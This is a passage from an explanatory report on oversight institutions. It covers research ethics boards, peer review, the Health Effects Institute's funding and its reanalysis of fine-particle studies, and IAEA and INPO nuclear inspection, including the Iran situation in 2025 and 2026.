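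The agencies also had poor information for deciding which boards to inspect. They rely partly on the number of studies each board reports, but one organisation with eight boards had entered its combined total under each of them, so it appeared to have eight times as many studies as it did.

### Whether the boards protect people

A RAND study of 263 boards in 2017 and 2018, which GAO cites, found that full reviews took an average of about 25 days at government boards and 44 days at university boards.

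IFP cites a review of 52 studies that found boards' judgements varied widely, even on identical protocols. Some disagreement is reasonable, because careful people can weigh the same risk differently. But the more boards disagree, the more a company gains from choosing which one reviews its research.

A 2015 survey of members of academic boards also provides some evidence on compliance. A quarter of those who reported conflicts of interest said they had voted on a study in which they had one. But the share of conflicted members who did not always declare their conflicts had fallen to 20 per cent, from 45 per cent in a 2005 survey.

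Nobody has shown how much safer the boards make the people who take part in research. GAO found that neither the FDA nor OHRP had assessed this, although official bodies had been urging the government to find a way since 1998. Ethical decisions have no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks. Whether participants are harmed doesn't reliably show how well a board did its job, because people can be hurt in a well-reviewed study and escape injury in a reckless one. Researchers, funders and hospitals also share responsibility for safety, so the board's own contribution is hard to isolate. The government considered collecting reports of medical harm in a national database, but dropped the idea after critics questioned whether the data would be a valid measure.

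One trial shows how hard it can be even to agree on whether a board made a mistake. Between 2004 and 2009, doctors at 22 American sites compared two ranges of oxygen levels for premature babies, both within the medical guidelines of the time. Babies in the lower range had less of an eye disease that can cause blindness, but significantly more of them died. In 2013 OHRP concluded that the board at the lead site had approved consent forms that omitted reasonably foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death. It then suspended enforcement action while it prepared guidance on how to define "reasonably foreseeable", which it was still finalising in January 2023.

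GAO listed indirect measures that experts had proposed, such as having outsiders observe board meetings, surveying participants, and sending boards mock protocols to see whether they spot the ethical problems. Mock protocols come closest to measuring false passes, and the undercover test was a crude version of this method. In 2023, GAO recommended that the agencies examine such methods with outside experts and use them where appropriate. The agencies held several meetings, and GAO has since marked the recommendation as implemented, even though the health department adopted no new measures.

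### Measuring quality and the proposal for non-profit boards

In 2018 the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch and others founded the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO) to work on this problem. According to a news release from Penn Medicine, where she worked, she argued that it is unclear whether the usual signs of a board's quality show that it makes good ethical decisions. Boards point to their compliance with regulations, their speed, the satisfaction of researchers and members, and their accreditation, which is based largely on policies and records. Even if one of these did show good decisions, she argued, it would not be clear what score is good enough.

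In 2020 Fernandez Lynch and Stephen Rosenfeld, who chaired the health department's advisory committee on research participants, proposed independent non-profit boards. Like the best commercial boards, these would be separate from research institutions and employ full-time expert reviewers, but they would put any surplus back into improving reviews. Because they wouldn't need to keep gaining market share, they could also test different ways of reviewing studies and publish the results.

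This would remove the pressure from shareholders, but not necessarily the pressure from clients. A non-profit board that depends on fees still loses income when a drug company goes elsewhere. To remove that pressure too, someone other than the company would have to assign the board, as the regulator now assigns auditors in Gujarat. IFP instead wants to give academics the right to choose any board that meets federal requirements. It expects competition to reduce delays and argues that outside boards would be more independent of universities. But if nobody can measure the quality of a board's decisions, researchers will find it much easier to compare boards on speed and price.

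### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has begun to focus on the boards that review the most research. An assessment it completed in 2024 found that independent boards handled about half of FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards selected for inspection. Inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times what the agency could manage. It therefore plans to inspect independent boards at least every five years and to set no fixed schedule for the rest. According to GAO, in December 2025 the FDA was still writing this plan into its procedures, and OHRP said staff cuts were holding back its own improvements.

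Other changes aim to make trials faster. The NIH has required a single board for the multi-site studies it funds since 2018, and a similar rule has covered most other federally funded research since 2020. In one vaccine trial, sites that relied on a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 at the others, according to IFP. FDA (2022) proposed extending the requirement to the trials it regulates, including those run by industry. The proposal is now part of Operation TrialBlazer, the agency's programme to speed up clinical trials, but it still needs formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026).

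A single review avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it also lets one lenient board approve a study for every site. Previously, each hospital's board could keep a study out of its own hospital. Experts told GAO that the effect on participants was unclear.

The government is also reconsidering payments to participants. On 22 June 2026 the health department's inspector general asked for comments on whether to create exceptions to anti-kickback rules for payments to people who join trials, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The request for information did not propose a rule. Larger payments could make it easier for people to take part, but boards would have to judge when the money was persuading someone to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse.

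### The harms that boards may not consider

Even a perfect board would miss some of the most serious risks of research, because the regulations exclude them from its review. Under Section 46.111 of the Common Rule, a board weighing risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval* and the Social Security Administration's copy of the rule both include this instruction.

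Suppose psychologists want to know which false political messages persuade people most. Volunteers read messages, answer questions and then learn which claims were untrue. The board must consider whether the study could upset or mislead them and whether their answers will stay private. It is not supposed to consider the risk that a government will later use the findings to deceive millions of people.

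The regulation is also lopsided. Boards must weigh the risks to participants against the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce. In doing so, they can count the value of that knowledge to society, but not the harm that others might do with it.

The boards' history helps explain this limit. Edgar and Rothman argue that after the trials of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg, experiments on people came to symbolise the limits of what society may demand of an individual. The boards' job was to protect the person in the experiment. There is also a practical argument for limiting them to that job. Five or more people at a hospital have no special ability to predict how people will use a discovery, and a board that could block research because of its likely effect on policy would have a dangerous power over what scientists may study.

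IRB review still leaves a large gap. Laboratory research on a virus, or research on a new kind of software, may involve no human subjects. An IRB would then have no reason to review it, even if the result might affect many people.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has tried to fill this gap with a separate panel. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the panel works and reports on its first year, when it reviewed proposals to a large grant programme for artificial intelligence research.

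Researchers who apply to a participating programme write a statement describing the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups within it and to the world, and commit to ways of reducing them. Academics from several disciplines read the statement and work with the researchers to improve it. The programme withholds the grant until this process is complete. The review's power comes from withholding the grant, so researchers who can find funding elsewhere can avoid it.

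In surveys and interviews after the first year, every researcher who responded was willing to submit future projects to the panel, and 58 per cent felt it had influenced the design of their research. The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse, and whether datasets represented the people they were meant to describe.

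The sample was small. The paper gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for the share who reported an influence on design, which is about what 15 out of 26 people would produce. The researchers were also describing their own behaviour, and they had reason to be polite about a panel that could block their future grants. Their answers suggest that researchers can tolerate this kind of review and that it can prompt some of them to think again. To find out whether it makes research safer, someone would have to compare the original proposals with what the researchers went on to do, and check whether they kept the commitments they had made to get the money.

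## Peer review and the Health Effects Institute

In peer review, specialists who took no part in a piece of research judge it before a journal publishes it or a funder pays for it. The editor or funder picks the reviewers, most of whom are unpaid. An author therefore can't hire a lenient reviewer, as Gujarat's factories could hire lenient auditors, and a reviewer who reports a fault doesn't lose a client.

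Peer review has its own weaknesses. In a small field, the only people able to judge a paper may be the author's friends or rivals. Unpaid reviewers gain little from doing a careful job, and nobody normally repeats their work to check it, the way engineering colleges repeated auditors' work in Gujarat. Reviewers usually read only the manuscript, not the raw data, so they see little that the public won't see later.

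The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American non-profit that studies air pollution, combines peer review with some of the access to private records that an auditor has. Its two main sponsors are the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, and the motor industry, and they are often on opposite sides.

### How well reviewers find faults

Journal editors have tested reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found about two on average. That year, William Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal a paper describing an invented trial of a migraine drug. Of the 203 who replied, 68 per cent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

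Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger test at the BMJ and published it in 2008. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into three reports of randomised trials. More than 600 reviewers agreed to take part, and between 418 and 522 reviewed each paper. On average they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing. The reviewers knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual, or less careful because no real publication was at stake.

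A journal usually asks more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers worked independently and each had a 29 per cent chance of spotting any given error, together they would find about 64 per cent of the errors, or nearly six of the nine. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. But an editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. In Schroter's study, reviewers who recommended rejection found more of the errors than those who didn't.

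It is hard to improve reviewers or to predict who will be good. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no improvement in their reports from training, mentoring and feedback, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. In one of these trials, reviewers spent just under two hours on a manuscript whether or not they had been trained. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) examined 2,856 reviews by 306 people and found that neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted who would write better reviews.

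Another test is whether two groups of reviewers reach the same decision. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26 per cent, and one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference accepted about 22.5 per cent of papers, and two committees accepting that share at random would have disagreed on about 35 per cent (2 × 0.225 × 0.775). The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23 per cent.

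Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. The reviewers' scores had no relationship with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

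This is somewhat reassuring for oversight, since an overseer's main job is to stop bad work. But an author can submit a rejected paper to another journal, much as a company refused by one ethics board can go to another. A weak paper with a 20 per cent chance of acceptance at each journal has a 67 per cent chance of getting into at least one of five. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal is therefore limited evidence that a study is sound, especially when a government wants to base an expensive regulation on it.

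### How HEI works

In the late 1970s the EPA and the carmakers disagreed about how harmful exhaust fumes were, and neither trusted the other's research. The agency's head and the industry's chief executives agreed to create a body both could trust, and launched HEI in 1980. By 1986 the EPA was sharing the cost with 24 makers of cars and engines, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986).

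The sponsors' main formal power is over the board of directors. According to a presentation by the Health Effects Institute, the EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board's members. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. None of the directors listed for 2025 came from the EPA or a car company. The chair, Richard Meserve, used to head the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

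HEI's Research Committee invites proposals on a topic, has outside experts assess them and selects the studies to fund. The board approves the choices after checking how the committee made them. When a study ends, a separate Review Committee examines the final report. Its members did not choose the study, so they have less reason to defend it. They write a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the report whether or not the results suit the sponsors.

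Ordinary journals can leave a study unpublished because its results are dull. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) avoids this problem. Its reviewers can criticise a weak study in print, but the public still sees it. HEI's conflict-of-interest policy lets sponsors' employees sit on some advisory groups, but only if those groups have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies.

### The dispute over two studies of fine particles

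In 1997 the EPA set new limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can travel deep into the lungs. It relied partly on two studies that had followed large groups of people for years and recorded who died.

Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years, starting in the mid-1970s. In 1993 they reported that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study used data that the American Cancer Society (ACS) had collected on 552,138 adults in 154 cities between 1982 and 1989. Among the 50 cities with data on fine particles, the death rate was 17 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least.

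Both studies used a Cox model, a standard way to compare death rates between groups. In simplified form, it gives a person's risk of dying at time t as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx + γz)

where h₀ is a baseline risk, x is the pollution in the person's city and z stands for other characteristics, such as age and smoking. The number β measures how much pollution raises the risk among people who are otherwise alike. The two headline figures cover different ranges of pollution, 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre in the Harvard study and 24.5 in the ACS study. Converted to the same increase of 10 micrograms, they become about 13 per cent and 7 per cent.

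Critics argued that z was incomplete. People in dirtier cities might smoke more, breathe more secondhand smoke or exercise less, and the model's estimate of deaths from pollution might then include deaths caused by these differences. Others objected that the studies had measured pollution for only one to nine years, too short a time to establish the effects of long-term exposure.

The critics could not check any of this without individual participants' records. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists wanted the data released, and some argued that the public had a right to anything produced with federal money. Harvard and the ACS had promised participants confidentiality, and the researchers had intellectual property rights in their data.

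In April 1997 a Harvard dean asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and offered it the study's records. The American Cancer Society later made the same offer for its own study. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how HEI chose who would see the records.

### Who got the data

HEI's board first appointed nine scientists to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies, but did not automatically exclude people who had taken a public position on the new limits. One of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar, had published criticism of the evidence linking particles to deaths. A separate advisory board included employees of General Motors, Mobil, the EPA and the American Lung Association. Its members could comment on the plan and early progress but did not run the analysis.

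Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The overseers considered whether applicants had done research to support one side of the argument over the limits, had worked closely with the original researchers, or had helped write the EPA's review of the science. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

In March 1998 all parties signed an agreement on the data. The original researchers kept ownership of their records. Krewski's team had to work on a secure computer system, keep participants' identities secret and return or dispose of the records afterwards. The original researchers answered questions and could publish a reply in the final report, but they took no part in the new analysis.

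This arrangement gave critics more than normal peer review would have, but less than the public release some had demanded. It was also slow. HEI published the results in July 2000, more than three years after Harvard's request and three years after the EPA set the limits.

### What the reanalysis found

In the first step, auditors drew random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study and compared them with the data the researchers had analysed.

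They found few mistakes in the Harvard records. A programming error had cut some participants' observation short, which lost about 1 per cent of total follow-up time, mostly in two of the cleaner cities. The published paper also had a typing error in the smoking figures, which the researchers had noticed too late to correct. The ACS study had larger gaps, because programming errors had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women. Including them slightly raised the estimated risk from pollution.

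A journal's reviewers would have had little chance of finding these errors, which appear only when someone compares the paper records with the computer files. Even the auditors could not check everything, because Harvard's original database of pollution readings no longer existed and the ACS researchers had never held the raw readings for their cities. Krewski's team therefore built its own pollution dataset for the ACS study from EPA databases, and got essentially the same results.

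The team then repeated the published calculations. It estimated a 28 per cent increase in deaths for the Harvard study, compared with 26 per cent in the original, and an 18 per cent increase for the ACS study, compared with 17 per cent.

Reproducing a number only shows that the researchers did their sums correctly. The critics' main complaint was that the model omitted other causes of death, so the team also tried many alternative models. It added characteristics of the participants, such as physical activity, lung function and marital status, and characteristics of the cities, such as income, temperature and the number of hospital beds. Most of these made little difference, but a few results complicated the original picture:

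- Among people who had not finished high school, pollution had a stronger association with death than among better-educated people.
- When the team allowed for the general fall in particle levels over the years of the Harvard study, the estimated effect shrank substantially, though it remained statistically significant.
- Neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates, so they do not provide fully independent evidence. Correcting for this reduced the estimated effect of particles in the ACS study but did not remove it.
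- Sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes partly from burning coal, also had an association with deaths. Including it in the model weakened the association for fine particles.

Krewski's team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the deaths. HEI's reviewers agreed, but warned that the correction for neighbouring cities might have gone too far, because fine particles spread across whole regions. They added that no single study of this kind can establish that pollution causes the deaths. A reanalysis retains any flaw in how the original researchers gathered their data, so HEI had confirmed the association in the data but not its cause.

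Later evidence supports the original finding. Harvard researchers followed the same participants until 2009, and *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, Laden and colleagues, 2012) estimated that each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles raised the death rate by 14 per cent, close to the 13 per cent implied by the 1993 result. Douglas Dockery worked on both studies, so the later one is not an independent replication.

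### How each side received it

The reanalysis largely vindicated the original researchers, and the EPA continued to rely on both studies when it next reviewed its limits. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) calls the project a model for HEI's later work, though HEI is not a neutral judge of its own projects.

Many opponents of the limits were not satisfied. In August 2013 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted to subpoena the EPA for the data behind the same two studies. In January 2021 the EPA issued a rule that would have given less weight to studies whose data others could not check, but a federal court struck it down within weeks.

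HEI had shown that the published numbers were right and that most of the critics' alternative explanations did not account for them. People who wanted to analyze the data themselves still could not, and a trusted intermediary's word did not satisfy them. Others may have objected mainly to the cost of the limits, in which case no reanalysis would have changed their minds.

### Objections to HEI

HEI cannot fine a carmaker, stop a product from going on sale or make the EPA act on its findings. Both sponsors may tolerate uncomfortable results partly because HEI lacks these powers. If it could impose penalties, the industry would have much more reason to fight over every appointment. But an advisory body depends on a regulator that uses its advice. Earthjustice, a group that litigates for environmental causes, says the EPA decided in January 2026 to stop counting the value of human lives in its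 analyses of air pollution rules. If so, even excellent evidence that a pollutant kills people may have less influence on the agency's decisions.

The sponsors also help decide what HEI studies. HEI consults them when it writes its five-year research plan, and the Research Committee then seeks studies that fit the plan. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how an industry can distort science without any researcher being dishonest. The industry can fund scientists whose existing views suit it, or pay for good research that directs attention to another cause. Coca-Cola, for example, has funded research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise.

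HEI's committees guard against the first tactic because they, not the companies, choose the scientists. They are less effective against the second because a question left out of the plan may never be studied. Still, HEI has published findings that the motor industry had little reason to welcome. In 2025 it reported that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies. The same study found little benefit from local measures to reduce traffic congestion, a disappointing result for some supporters of regulation.

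A third objection is that neither sponsor is committed to keep paying, so either can leave. Both have reasons to stay, because a sponsor that left after an unwelcome finding would appear to be punishing the institute for it, and its opponent would become the main funder of research that could affect the departing sponsor.

### HEI's money in 2025 and 2026

HEI describes its funding as balanced between the EPA and the motor industry, but its accounts for the year to June 2025 show that the funding is more complicated than that.

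| Income, $ million | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | 4.30 | 2.22 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.38 | 5.14 |
| Industry contributions | 5.27 | 5.25 |
| Other | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Total | 12.97 | 13.25 |

The EPA's grants for the main programme fell by 48 per cent, and its share of the combined total of those grants and the industry's contributions dropped from 45 to 30 per cent. But the agency more than doubled its payments for a separate programme on oil and gas development, which has its own research and review committees. Including those payments, the EPA supplied about 56 per cent of HEI's total income. The industry figure may include money from outside the motor industry, since HEI's supporters include ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute.

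HEI spent about $2.5 million more than it received that year, after a deficit of $2.2 million the year before. Its net assets fell to $5.9 million, which would cover less than five months of spending. If it lost a major sponsor, it would soon need deep cuts to survive.

In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI a new grant of $15 million, to run until August 2030, according to HigherGov, a company that republishes federal award records. This averages $3 million a year, more than the EPA's main grants provided in the year to June 2025 but well below the $4.3 million of the year before. The record lists American energy dominance and car-industry jobs, as well as clean air, among the government goals the grant is meant to serve. These goals show how the current EPA justifies the funding, but they are not evidence of interference in the research.

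A five-year grant gives HEI some protection from yearly budget fights, although a federal agency can end a grant early. The EPA's own finances are uncertain. In 2025 the agency announced plans to close its Office of Research and Development, which employed more than 1,500 people, according to Scientific American. HEI lists that office among its sponsors, but the new grant came from the EPA's air office.

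The president proposed halving the EPA's budget for the 2026 financial year. Congress cut it by only 4 per cent, according to Healthy Schools Network's *EPA’s School Environment Health Program Supported by Congress*. The president then asked for a 52 per cent cut for 2027, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA Administrator Zeldin to Testify Before Congress*. Both organisations campaign for a stronger EPA, but the size of the proposed cuts is a matter of fact. A cut that large would put pressure on the agency to end any grant it was free to end.

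### When joint funding protects independence

Joint funding works best when the sponsors want opposite answers. Suppose a regulator and an industry each pay half of a body's budget. The body risks losing the industry's half if it exaggerates the harm from a pollutant, and the regulator's half if it understates it. An accurate finding may still anger one sponsor, but the body can hope to keep the other's half, whereas an auditor in Gujarat's old system had no second sponsor.

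Pressure from both sides can also make a body timid. It could study only safe questions, or hedge its conclusions until both sponsors could accept them. HEI's decision to take on the reanalysis is only modest evidence against this, since the EPA and the industry both supported the project before anyone knew the result.

Joint funding gives each sponsor a veto if both must approve every study or report, and the public will then see only what suits them both. HEI's sponsors instead jointly approve its board of directors, before they know what a particular study will find. This still gives them considerable power, because a sponsor unhappy with HEI's work could refuse to accept new directors until it got more sympathetic ones. Long, staggered terms for directors would make this harder, as would grants that do not all expire together.

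Equal funding from the EPA and the carmakers protects HEI only while the two have opposing interests. A regulator that has promoted a new fuel may be as reluctant as the manufacturer to learn that it is harmful. A change of government can also align the sponsors' interests. If the EPA's leaders and the carmakers both want looser limits on exhaust fumes, both would prefer the same answer from HEI. HEI would then have to rely on its committees' freedom to choose studies and its practice of publishing every result, and it would still have to ask the EPA for another grant by 2030.

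## Two kinds of nuclear inspection

The companies that run American nuclear power plants pay for their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and sit on its board, so on paper it has very little independence. INPO scores how well each plant runs and tells the company in private.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, has 180 member governments, and its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. Although it looks much stronger than INPO, it has lost track of a large stock of uranium in Iran, while American reactors have become far more reliable since INPO began work.

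### How the IAEA inspects a country

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to make them and agreed to let the IAEA check. These checks, known as safeguards, follow roughly the same steps everywhere.

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors compare the design with the actual building to confirm that the description is complete and that nobody has misused the plant, as NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, explains.
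2. Inspectors compare the plant's books with the state's reports, then check that the material is really there. The IAEA likens this to the audit of a bank.
3. Inspectors put seals on containers and equipment, and install cameras in places such as the storage areas for used fuel. On later visits they look for signs of tampering.
4. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect dust, a method that Wagman, in *Life cycle of a sample*, describes. Laboratories receive the samples anonymously, according to Foro Nuclear's *The work of nuclear safeguards inspectors*. Specks of uranium or plutonium can reveal work that the state never declared.
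5. The IAEA combines these findings with other information, such as satellite images, and draws a yearly conclusion about each state.
6. If a serious problem remains, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit. The board can find the state in breach of its obligations and refer it to the UN Security Council.

The accounting in the second step is a simple sum. For one plant over one period,

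MUF = (B + I − O) − E

where B is the material at the beginning, I is what came in, O is what went out and E is what inspectors find at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30 should have 110. If inspectors find 107, the MUF is 3.

A gap like this doesn't prove theft, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA judges gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Suppose a plant handles 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. Its records could be off by 50 kilograms, enough for six bombs, even if nobody had taken anything. Seals and cameras therefore matter more than accounting at a plant of that size.

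Reactor fuel is easier to check because it comes in items that inspectors can count, and they need not examine every one. If a state has replaced 10 of 200 items with dummies, inspectors who examine 40 at random have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one dummy. Gujarat's back-checks also relied on random sampling.

The IAEA's inspection work is large in scale but spread thinly across many sites. In one year, it carried out 2,975 field verifications at 1,353 facilities and other locations, collected about 1,100 samples and maintained 1,414 cameras. Its inspectors also spent 271 days in quarantine that year.

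Some countries open much less to inspection than others. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, which had nuclear weapons before the treaty, let the IAEA inspect selected facilities under voluntary agreements. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the IAEA's conclusions cover only the items under safeguards, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

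### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, mainly the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Before 1991 they reported no diversion of nuclear material. After Iraq lost the Gulf War that year, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings not on the inspectors' list.

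In the earlier inspections, inspectors had mostly checked whether the declared material was where Iraq said it was. A state that builds a secret plant doesn't declare it, so they could check the declaration perfectly and still miss the weapons programme.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement meant to close this gap. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can also visit places beyond the declared plants, sometimes at a day's notice, and take samples there. The IAEA calls this "complementary access". In 2014 inspectors used it 78 times, compared with more than 2,700 ordinary inspections and design checks, according to the IAEA (2015).

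Where the protocol is in force and inspectors have found no sign of hidden activity, the IAEA can also conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Elsewhere it usually vouches only for the declared material. But states choose whether to accept the protocol. By the IAEA's count, 140 of the 189 states with safeguards agreements had it in force. Iran applied it for several years without ratifying it, and stopped in 2021.

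### Who pays the IAEA

The IAEA bills its member states every year on a fixed scale, and richer countries pay more. A country under suspicion usually supplies only a small part of the budget, so it can't cut off the inspectors' funding. The large contributors could, and the members together have kept the IAEA short of money for decades. They allowed almost no budget growth above inflation from the mid-1980s to 2003.

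The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. Its staff had proposed a rise of 3.8 per cent a year to keep up with prices, but the members agreed to no rise. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts the reduction from that proposal at €51 million over two years. About €17 million falls in 2026 and €34 million in 2027, because the second year loses both increases. The EU has warned that a series of such budgets amounts to cuts in real terms and can't continue for long.

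Verification gets €171.4 million for its running costs in 2026, or 39 per cent of the IAEA's operating budget. It got €131 million in 2014, so its funding has risen by a little over 2 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, although the two figures may not count shared office costs in the same way.

The regular budget doesn't cover 23 per cent of the verification department's planned spending, made up of €40.2 million for running costs and €11.1 million for investment. The IAEA hopes to raise this money from voluntary contributions. Nuclear security, the programme that helps states guard material against theft, is much worse off, with €43 million of its €50 million unfunded. Donors can stop giving at any time, and they can favour work that suits their own foreign policy.

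States also pay their compulsory bills late. The EU said that €124.2 million of regular contributions was still unpaid; the IAEA had billed its members €439 million for 2025. In another statement, the EU said that more than half of the members had not yet paid, including some of the largest contributors, and warned of a "looming liquidity crisis". A government can therefore weaken the inspectors by delaying its payment, without voting against their budget, and others can't easily tell whether it is protesting or short of money.

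### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by repeatedly failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work in Iran when the attacks began, and at the end of June it decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. These dates come from *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, which says it is the text of the IAEA's latest report.

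According to the same text, Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that no state can suspend its safeguards obligations. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites, including a research reactor in Tehran, but not to the bombed ones, according to *Grossi*, a report by the Iranian news agency ABNA. On 20 November Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities.

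By mid-November 2026 the situation was worse than a year earlier. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but had no access to Iran's other facilities. The IAEA said in its 13 November report that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

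The most worrying material is uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it on 13 June 2025. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran can now verify how much is left or where it is. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

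None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. In October, Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Iran says it won't admit inspectors to those facilities until the war has ended permanently and its conditions have been met. A country under attack also has reason to fear that an inspection report will help its enemies choose targets. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation.

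Before the bombing, detection had worked fairly well. The inspectors could estimate Iran's most dangerous stock to a fraction of a kilogram, and they had warned about undeclared sites for years. But they could not make Iran answer their questions, nor could they stop other countries from attacking the places they were inspecting.

### Detection without enforcement

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time since 2006. The IAEA can take no further steps. The council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can block either action. The council imposed sanctions on Iran after the 2006 referral.

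The IAEA had less success with North Korea. In 1992 its inspectors took samples which suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The board reported this to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Inspectors found the problem in North Korea 14 years before the bomb, so it would be unfair to call the bomb a failure of inspection. Inspection did fail in Iraq before 1991, and the remedy was better access. Neither better access nor a larger budget would have made the Security Council act against North Korea. Inspection still has some value without enforcement, because a warning gives other governments time to negotiate or impose their own sanctions. A state that expects to be caught may also never start a weapons programme, though nobody can count how often this has happened.

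### How reactor owners came to inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Later that year the companies that operated American reactors founded INPO, a decision influenced partly by the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The companies feared that an accident at one of them could ruin them all. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan suggests that they were right to worry. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) notes that it ended hopes of a nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany to close its reactors.

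Membership is voluntary, but every American company with a nuclear power plant belongs. The country has 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

INPO's operating budget is about $110 million a year, or a little over $1 million for each American reactor. Most of it comes from dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors a member has. The figures come from a chapter that INPO developed about its own work for the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

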